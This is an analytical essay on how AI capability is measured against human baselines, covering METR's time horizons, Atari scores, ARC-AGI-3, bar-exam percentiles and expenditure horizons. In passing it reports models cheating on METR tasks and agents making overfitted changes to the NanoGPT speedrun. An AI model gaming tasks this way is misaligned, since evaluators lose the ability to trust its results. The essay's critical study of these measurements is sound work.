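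The statistical defence works for random errors. Suppose people's times on the same task typically differ from the task's average by a factor of 2.3. The average of three times will still often be wrong by a factor of 1.6. But if the errors are independent, some tasks will be rated too long and others too short, and the average error over 150 tasks shrinks to about 4%. An error shared by all the baseliners does not shrink. For example, they may all be faster than typical engineers if they all come from METR's circle. Witkin is therefore right that METR's hours may not be a typical engineer's hours. His point is a weaker objection to the trend, as long as METR draws on the same sort of people for short and long tasks.

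Poorly described baselines are a wider problem in AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* cites Wei and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, for the complaint that developers claim scores "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. STREAM's recommendations also cover how testers elicited human performance, and ask developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

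METR does better than that on most points, since it has published its baseliners' qualifications, incentives and success rates, but outside analysts lack some of the raw data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the trend, therefore had to treat the human times as exactly known, and warns that its margins of error are too narrow.

### Tasks that nobody timed

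For some tasks, METR has no successful human attempt to average. Kwa and colleagues estimated the length of these tasks from informal test runs and the times for similar tasks. *Think Fast* instead describes HCAST's substitute as a forecast by the task's creator. In TH1.1, METR relied on estimates for most tasks of eight hours or more.

Estimates of how long tasks take people can be badly wrong. abstractapplic (2025), in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, reports that METR's data put the easy version of the writer's own task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, cites such estimates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as one reason time horizons for the latest models are much noisier than those of 2025.

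Kwa and colleagues checked some time estimates when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public code repositories. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave six of the problems to their own contractors. Four were rated at under 15 minutes, a category to which the researchers had assigned a typical time of 3.9 minutes, but they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, rated at one to four hours, took between two and three hours, as expected.

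The ratings for the easy tasks were about eight times too short for someone without context, while those for the harder tasks were about right. This made the weaker models look worse than they were. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than six minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes respectively. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the ratings may explain the shorter doubling time. Six problems are too few to prove this, but they show how an error that changes with task length can look like faster progress.

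METR has found similar exponential trends outside software. Witkin replied, in a comment on Transformer, which published his critique, that many of the time horizons in that comparison also rest on annotators' guesses. If people who guess tend to make the same mistakes in every field, the similar trends are weaker evidence that METR's results do not depend on its own baseliners.

### How much the errors matter

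On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that accounted for several of these problems together. It gave the human times a margin of error that reflected failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks whose times were only estimated, and carried that error through to the horizons and the doubling time. The code is public, and an AI system wrote practically all of it.

Uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, which fits METR's claim that random errors matter little. Errors that all ran in the same direction shifted the horizons themselves by up to a factor of 2.3 but barely changed the doubling time.

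The doubling time is so stable because horizons span a wide range. They grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, or about 13 doublings. Counting failed attempts raised horizons by at most 47%. Even if only the newest model's horizon had risen by that much, this would add little more than half a doubling to the 13.

Errors in estimated task lengths matter more over shorter periods. METR's January note cites a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, that such errors for long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. If METR has rated five-hour tasks 50% too long relative to one-hour tasks, the real increase was 1.8 doublings, and the doubling time for that period was about a third longer than it seemed.

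The error could also go in the other direction. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, its time ratings for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In METR's formula, success depends on the ratio between the agent's horizon and the task's human time. If every human time doubles, every horizon doubles too, and the ratio between any two systems' horizons stays the same. If METR had timed people who worked ten times faster on every task, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would still be about 90 times as long as the first GPT-4's. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor therefore does not affect comparisons between systems that attempt the same tasks, whatever their architecture.

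But familiarity with the work speeds people up more on some tasks than on others. Knowing a repository helps an engineer fix it faster but hardly helps with a self-contained puzzle. Suppose a collection has twenty 15-minute tasks and twenty tasks that take contractors four hours, and that ten of the four-hour tasks are repository repairs and ten are puzzles. Systems A and B each complete 18 of the short tasks. A also completes eight repairs and two puzzles, while B completes two repairs and eight puzzles. Both complete half of the four-hour tasks, so both have a horizon of four hours.

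If we instead rate the repairs by a maintainer's time, say 24 minutes, and leave the puzzles at four hours, A completes most of the 24-minute tasks and few of the four-hour ones, and its horizon falls to about an hour and a quarter. B fails most of the 24-minute tasks and completes most of the four-hour ones. Its success no longer declines with task length, so the formula cannot give it a meaningful horizon. The two systems were equal when the repairs were rated by one group of people's time and are very different when rated by another's, although neither system has changed.

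If A and B had completed the same tasks, the new ratings would have affected them equally. Language models come fairly close to succeeding on the same tasks as one another, and task length explains only part of this similarity. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length predicted, and found that these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. A wrong rating for one kind of task therefore tends to distort all their horizons in a similar way, but it may not have the same effect on a system with different strengths and weaknesses.

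Published answers could cause a similar problem. Witkin notes that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which language models have probably seen in training. This may inflate all the models' horizons without greatly changing their order. A system trained on something other than internet text would not get this help, so it would look less capable relative to language models than it is.

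## Scores, actions, percentiles and money as human-referenced units

Game points and exam marks are easier to record than human time, and researchers used them to compare machines with people long before METR introduced its time horizon. In several cases, other researchers later repeated the comparison with different people or different software and reached a different conclusion about the machine.

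### Points relative to a human player

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes DQN, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari 2600 video games. DQN is a neural network that receives the screen image and the score. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that lead to more points.

An average of raw points would be meaningless, since a good round brings a few points in one game and hundreds of thousands in another. Mnih and colleagues therefore converted each result into what researchers now call a human-normalized score:

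$$\text{human-normalized score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Here "random" is the score of a player that presses buttons at random, which earns points in some games. Random play is at 0% on this scale and the human player is at 100%. In Alien, for example, later researchers mostly use a random score of about 230 and a human score of about 7,100. An agent that scores 3,700 is about halfway between them, so its human-normalized score is about 50%.

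The human player was a single professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played about twenty rounds of up to five minutes with the sound off. DQN trained on each game for the equivalent of 38 days. Mnih and colleagues counted scores above 75% as human level, and DQN reached that level in 29 of the 49 games. Its results varied widely, from far above the tester in Video Pinball to no better than random play in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning a long way ahead.

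Five years later, *Agent57* (2020) presented a DeepMind program that beat the human baseline on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. But the score doesn't adjust for practice. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored about 3,100 points in Alien after a billion frames of play and about 253,000 after 90 billion. At 60 frames a second, that is about six months and 47 years of continuous play. Its human-normalized score rose from roughly 42% to 3,660%, both measured against a person with two hours' practice.

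The choice of person matters just as much. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, had already objected to the professional tester's scores, which they call a beginner's baseline. They collected the world records for 58 Atari games and found that the median record was 4,400% on the usual scale, where the tester's score is 100%. The median for Rainbow, one of the best programs at the time, was about 200%. With the world records as 100% instead, the same Rainbow scores had a median of 4.2%, and Rainbow beat the record in only two games.

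The time limit on play explains little of the gap between Rainbow and the human records. Record holders played for hours, while researchers usually stopped the program after 30 minutes. This matters in an easy game like Atlantis, where a good agent never dies and the score depends mostly on how long the game runs. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and let it play practically without limit, its median score rose only from 2.61% to 2.83% of the record.

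*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same objection to the claims that followed Agent57, and recommends world records as the standard. But a world record isn't a neutral choice either, because it is the best result from everyone who ever submitted a score, some of whom may have specialised in one game for years. *Agent57* showed that one program could beat a briefly trained professional in every game, which is a real achievement but a weaker one than "superhuman" suggests.

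Changing the reference person can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose random play scores zero in two games and the tester scores 1,000 in each, while the records are 2,000 and 100,000. System A scores 3,000 in the first game and 1,000 in the second, and system B scores 1,000 in the first and 3,000 in the second. Relative to the tester, both average 200%. Relative to the records, A averages about 76% and B about 27%, because the record is much further above the tester's score in the second game. The ranking would not reverse if the two systems had the same strengths, so the risk is greatest when their designs differ.

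Some newer tests avoid depending on one person. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for playing visual games, reports that the AI GameStore benchmark sets the median human score in each game to 100.

### Actions relative to a first-time player

ARC-AGI-3 measures how quickly a player learns a game, which the Atari scores did not measure. It comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose co-founder François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games played on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, so knowledge from books or the internet should help little.

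The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level that the AI system completes, it compares the system's number of actions $a$ with a human baseline $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

*VISTA* gives this form for the official scoring program. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* also squares the cap, which would allow 132%, but the accompanying text gives a maximum of 115%. A system that takes as many actions as the baseline scores 100% for the level, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The square is meant to separate near-human play from clumsy play, since without it a system that took twice as many actions would still score 50%.

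Later levels count for more, because the first one is a tutorial that a player may complete by luck. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level and a system completes only the first four levels, in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 25%, 6.25% and 0%. The weighted average is 16.7%, although the system completed 80% of the levels. A further rule caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so efficiency on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones. The total score is the average over all games.

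To obtain the baselines, ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, with about ten people per game. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median count, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. Until April 2026, it used the second-best person's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that an unlucky early choice could make that tighter baseline unreachable, however well someone played afterwards.

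If five people complete a level in 8, 12, 20, 30 and 44 actions, a system that needs 24 actions scores 25% against the second-best person and 69% against the median. ARC Prize reported that the new rules, which also raised the cap from 100% to 115%, added only half a percentage point to scores. But the best AI systems scored below 1% at the time, so even a large relative increase would have been small in percentage points.

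ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the people who tried each game completed it. People succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. Only two of the twelve people who played the game sp80 finished it, so the baseline for its last level is the slower of those two. The baseline excludes people who failed, as METR's task times do. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, a system that scored 48% would match the average tester, although the score looks like half of human performance.

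The human players weren't trying to save actions either. ARC Prize paid them a fixed fee plus $5 for each game completed, with no bonus for efficiency. AI systems also don't know the scoring rule, since they are instructed only to win. The comparison is fair in that respect, but people who knew that actions counted might have set a tougher baseline.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for Astra on the same 55 games, with the same human baselines. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, Provider Adapter.

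The harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. The Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model keeps only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap remains when that setting is the same.

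| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the least reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with the most reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is large in either case, but the popular comparison includes the effect of better memory as well as that of a better model.

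OpenAI had found the same effect in Sol two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept Sol's reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting the oldest part. Without these settings, Sol had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature, so it considers the higher score more representative.

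ARC Prize uses a minimal harness because a harness can contain a good deal of its designers' own intelligence. In one variant of a public game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harnesses reveal little about general ability, and that a truly general system shouldn't need them. A common interface also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies.

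But a common interface isn't equally suitable for all designs. People taking a test remember their own reasoning between moves, and the Provider Adapter is closer to that condition. For a system with a different architecture, perhaps one whose memory consists of continuous changes inside the network, testers would have to decide again what it may keep. That decision made a difference of 37 percentage points for Astra, and the human baseline didn't help in making it.

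In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep separating machines from people even after machines could solve the games, but it found that current language models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Programs that search by brute force still need far more actions. Action counts may therefore be better for distinguishing kinds of system than for distinguishing one language model from another.

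### Rank among people

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower than the person or machine in question:

$$\text{percentile} = 100 \times \frac{\text{people in the group who scored lower}}{\text{people in the group}}$$

A machine that scores higher than 90 of 100 candidates is at the 90th percentile. Without the 50 lowest-scoring candidates, it scores higher than 40 of the remaining 50, so the same answers put it at the 80th percentile.

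When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez traced that percentile to figures for the February exam in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, and they score well below the usual level. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's rank against other groups of test-takers.

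| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July test-takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Comparing GPT-4 with people who passed the exam seems the most relevant to whether it could do a lawyer's job, since they are the ones who may practise. Among them, GPT-4 was about average on the whole exam but near the bottom on the essays, which resemble legal work more than the multiple-choice questions do. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted its essay marks, because the graders hadn't followed the official procedure. The ranks in the table are based on the reported score of 298, so they could still be too high.

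On a single exam, changing the comparison group can change the percentile gap between two machines but cannot reverse their order, because a higher score never gives a lower percentile. Where candidates' scores are close together, a few more points can move a machine past a third of the group, while the same gain near the top may make no difference. All machines that outscore every person share the top percentile, however much they differ.

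The percentile grades "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" come from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The scale also has a lower grade, "emerging", for systems that equal or slightly exceed an unskilled person, and a higher one, "superhuman", for systems that outperform everyone. Morris and colleagues grade narrow and general ability separately. They rated the chess program Stockfish superhuman in its narrow field, and ChatGPT only emerging as a general system.

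The scheme compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. A system that writes English, for example, is compared with people who are fluent and literate in English. This excludes people who would make the rank meaningless, but it still leaves a wide choice of comparison group. "People with legal skill" could mean any group in Martínez's table except perhaps the first.

A general grade also requires a system to reach the percentile on most cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues left the list of tasks and the exact share to future benchmarks. Suppose the list had ten tasks and a system needed the 50th percentile on six of them. One system might pass only tasks one to six and another only tasks five to ten. Both would be "competent", though they would have passed only two of the same tasks. OpenAI's GDPval has a similar reference group, but it reports how often graders prefer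 a system's work to an experienced professional's instead of a percentile.

### Results for an equal budget

A person and a machine can also get the same resources, so that the comparison is between what each achieves with them. METR's RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), whose seven machine-learning problems later became part of the time-horizon collection, compared them for equal amounts of working time. On each problem, the starting program counts as zero and a strong reference solution as one:

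$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{start}}{\text{reference} - \text{start}}$$

Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour budget covered several separate attempts, of which only the best counted, and agents could divide their hours into many short runs.

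Whether agents or experts score higher thus depends on the time budget. Agents were ahead at two hours and experts at 32, so either result alone would be misleading. The agents' speed helped them early on, but the experts made better use of additional time. Agents also cost far less for the same amount of time. An eight-hour run cost about $120 in model fees, while the average expert received about $1,850.

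METR (2026) turned the point where the two curves cross into a measure of its own, the expenditure horizon. If $A(x)$ is the improvement an agent achieves with $x$ dollars, and $H(x)$ is the improvement people achieve with the same amount, the expenditure horizon is the budget $x^*$ at which

$$A(x^*) = H(x^*)$$

The agent is a better buy than people below this budget and a worse one above it. The calculation measures effort in money instead of hours, so it can include the cost of running experiments. It measures results by the size of the improvement instead of pass or fail.

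METR estimated how much human work it takes to speed up training in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their improvements took them 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates of the work behind the other steps and arrived at about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500.

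The agents started from the record of March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest. For $3,300, Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.3%, as much as people would have for the same money. These horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

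These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. METR recalculated two of them for cheaper and more expensive human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. GPT-5.5 is ahead at the lowest human cost, and Opus 4.8 is ahead at the other two. With METR's time horizon, an error that affects all human times equally leaves the ratios between systems unchanged. The expenditure horizon scales in proportion to the human cost only once an agent has stopped making progress, because its total gain is then fixed. This is roughly what happens in the table between $2,500 and $10,000. Between $1,000 and $2,500, however, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes more than 27 times as long, because the agent was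 still improving the program at nearly the rate people do for the same money. Its curve therefore runs close to the human line, and a small change in the line's slope moves the crossing point a long way.

The human cost is also hard to estimate. METR's figure leaves out the roughly 500 hours one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the contributors' own computing costs, which were modest. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the agents' costs, partly because METR's harness gave them constant access to 32 graphics processors. METR thinks a more economical harness would lower the costs without changing the horizons dramatically.

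The agents' improvements were also less useful than the same speed-up from a person. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some because they were fitted too closely to the exact finishing line, and described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The horizons in the table include the gains from the rejected changes.

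An agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget can't simply run twice to beat them on a $2,000 budget. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. An agent can reach only certain apples, and once it has picked them, a second run has none left to pick. People can reach higher, so they continue to make progress. This also means that an agent's horizon will be shorter if similar agents have already worked on the problem, as they had in the speedrun, where at least one earlier record came from an AI system.

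The order of testing could therefore favour a new architecture. If language models have already found the improvements they are good at finding, the next language model has few left to find. A system with different strengths might find improvements that language models missed and get a longer horizon, even if it would have done no better than a language model on the original program.

The measure also stops working if agents become so good that their returns no longer fall behind people's as spending grows, because the curves then never cross and there is no horizon to report. In a second note from July, METR (2026) says more generally that comparison with people helps predict how systems will do on entirely new tasks, but that many human benchmarks stop being useful as models become very capable.

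A system can also perform better than people and still cost more. Astra used fewer actions than most people on ARC-AGI-3, but its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. By contrast, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what people would cost.

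### What each unit assumes about the machine

A human-normalized score assumes that the machine can take the test. DQN could process the screen images and control the game. A system that accepts only text would do no better than random play on Atari games, so it would score 0%, the same as a system that can process the images but plays badly. A converter from images to text could let it play, but its score would then depend partly on the converter.

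Action counts are comparable only if the machine and the person take comparable steps. ARC Prize ensured this by designing games that wait for the player's next move and have at most seven controls. A robot arm whose motors receive a thousand commands a second has no obvious equivalent of a move. The count also excludes thinking, because it includes only moves made in the game. In another harness that let it run code, Astra wrote programs for a maze game that planned routes, modelled combat and predicted the guards' patrols. A system can try thousands of moves in such a simulation before making one that counts. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

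A percentile is informative about a machine only if ranks in the human population mean something for that machine. A law graduate who does well in the bar exam can probably also follow a client's story and notice when a document is missing, because these abilities tend to go together in people who have studied law. The exam tests little of this, so someone would have to check those abilities separately in a machine with the same rank.

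Comparing humans and AI systems in money requires a meaningful price for the work of each. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun mostly weren't paid, so METR had to assume a wage. For the agents, it could use what companies charge for models and processors. An experimental system on hardware that exists in only one laboratory has no such price. Its expenditure horizon would change if the hardware went into mass production, even if the system stayed the same.

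## Do tasks that take people longer defeat machines more often?

A time horizon makes sense only if a machine succeeds less often as tasks take people longer. Otherwise there is no particular length at which it starts to fail more often than it succeeds. Machines don't necessarily follow this pattern. Adding up a hundred thousand numbers takes a person days and a computer a fraction of a second, so for the computer that task is easier than many that people finish in a minute. Researchers have to test whether human time tracks difficulty for a given kind of machine, and they can use METR's data to do this only for language models.

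### How well human time predicts success

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of the time the task takes people. A straight line accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks. That is a strong relationship for a predictor that includes nothing about what the task involves.

The relationship between human time and model success is strong partly because the tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an average success rate of nearly 100% on the SWAA tasks, which take people seconds, 58% on HCAST, where most tasks take minutes or hours, and 4% on the eight-hour RE-Bench problems. Human time will look like a good predictor across such different groups even if it hardly separates a five-minute task from a twenty-minute one. Averaging over models also strengthens the relationship, because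 it hides cases in which one model fails a task that equally strong models complete.

Errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual human attempts lie within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. If a task's rating is three times too long, models will seem to do surprisingly well on it. Some of the variation that length doesn't explain therefore comes from the ratings rather than the tasks. METR calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, and considers this and the choice of tasks the biggest sources of uncertainty in its results.

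### Tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests

Kwa and colleagues read through agents' runs and noticed that agents struggled without clear feedback. In two of the hardest tasks for their length, the agent must work out a hidden function, and every test of the function carries a penalty. Agents also rarely looked for information they needed. In a task with an unfamiliar programming interface, they typically guessed its commands and opened the documentation only after getting an error.

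Kwa and colleagues called such tasks "messy" and tried to measure the effect. They listed 16 features that make real work hard, such as a limited resource, irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change on their own, an opponent, or no way to check the answer. Two contractors and a researcher gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so METR's collection cannot show how agents would do on work that messy.

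Among tasks of the same length, each additional point on the messiness score lowered success rates by roughly 8%. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length didn't explain. But on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both messier and cleaner tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the messiness features partly because these seemed hard for the models of the time, so the score may work less well for later models. It would be an even weaker guide to a system that isn't a language model.

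In one experiment, a change that slowed people down made the task easier for a model. The original task asks for a fact from "the AR report", a document somewhere in a set of folders. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly. This was a single task with about a hundred runs, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

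Another researcher later looked for features that make METR's tasks unexpectedly easy or hard for newer models. The researcher had GPT-5.4 explore the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and grade them on about 25 features, including whether an agent can easily check its score, whether the task resembles common training material, and whether it requires new ideas. The researcher then took two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2, and versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus, and compared the grades with how much better or worse each model did than its time horizon predicted. Only one feature, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on only one of three measures.

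The researcher still believes that the models' abilities are uneven and suspects that the method is at fault. GPT-5.4's grades may be unreliable, the human times are noisy, and METR counts a run as a failure if the model cheated, even if it could have done the task honestly. The result doesn't contradict the messiness finding, which came from human grades, older models and a combined score. But it means nobody has a tested list of features for correcting a task's human time, even for language models.

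### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 with results from 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a function $f$ whose shape depends on the data:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$, and $\beta$ is a slope that all systems share. If $f$ is a straight line, this is METR's formula with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline for $f$, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can rise steeply in one place and gently in another. They did not let it fall, so longer tasks can never count as easier on average.

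This first model still gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian therefore built a second, an item response model, in which each task has a difficulty $\theta_i$ of its own:

$$\theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \xi_{\text{family}} + \varepsilon_i$$

Human time sets the expected difficulty. The term $\xi_{\text{family}}$ is the amount by which a family of similar tasks is harder or easier than expected, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining deviation of the individual task. A computer starts with a rough $f$, uses it and the systems' results to estimate difficulties and abilities, uses those estimates to improve $f$, and repeats until the estimates settle. A system's horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate, averaged over the spread of difficulties at that length, is 50%.

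The estimated $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat part, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by one unit per doubling of human time on the straight parts and by a tenth of a unit in the flat part. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so a system would need about 0.33 units more ability for the first increase and 3.3 for the second.

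To check that the new curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their two models to four fifths of the task families and predicted the results for the rest. Both models beat the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the estimated horizons of recent systems hardly change.

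Nguyen and Fithian do not explain the flat stretch, but the time METR's baseliners spent on instructions and submission in short tasks may have caused it. A 12-minute task may contain little more real work than a six-minute one.

METR's own chart largely avoids the problem, though not by design. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the systems' abilities $\alpha_j$ on a suitably rescaled axis, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons (correlation close to 1). METR's straight line uses results from tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has little influence on how far apart it places the systems. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore correspond quite well to equal gains in ability, but the minutes on its axis are wrong for some systems. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons give better estimates of the minutes, but equal distances between them don't mean equal gains. A chart can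 get both the distances and the minutes right only if difficulty rises steadily with human time.

All the results behind the function $f$ come from language models, so it converts human time into difficulty for those models. For another architecture, the curve might be flat over a different range of times. Different tasks might also be hard for that architecture, and then the second model would not fit, because it assigns each task one difficulty for all systems. Even for language models, the curve could bend again beyond 30 hours, where METR's data end.

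### A half-life for AI agents

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation of why success falls with length. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, as measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

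$$p = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

If a long task were a chain of short ones, and failing any of them ruined the whole, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Such a pattern would also mean that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The formula also predicts the horizons for other success rates. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $t/T_{50} = \ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. His curve, which has one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's first results about as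 well as METR's own curve.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits this pattern much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original collection of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the pattern predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

That figure is probably too low. METR published it before correcting a penalty that made its curves too flat and lowered 80% horizons for all models. Language models also occasionally fail easy tasks, and the curve is very sensitive to those failures. METR showed this with Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. It fell because the curve no longer had to stay flat to allow for failures on easy tasks.

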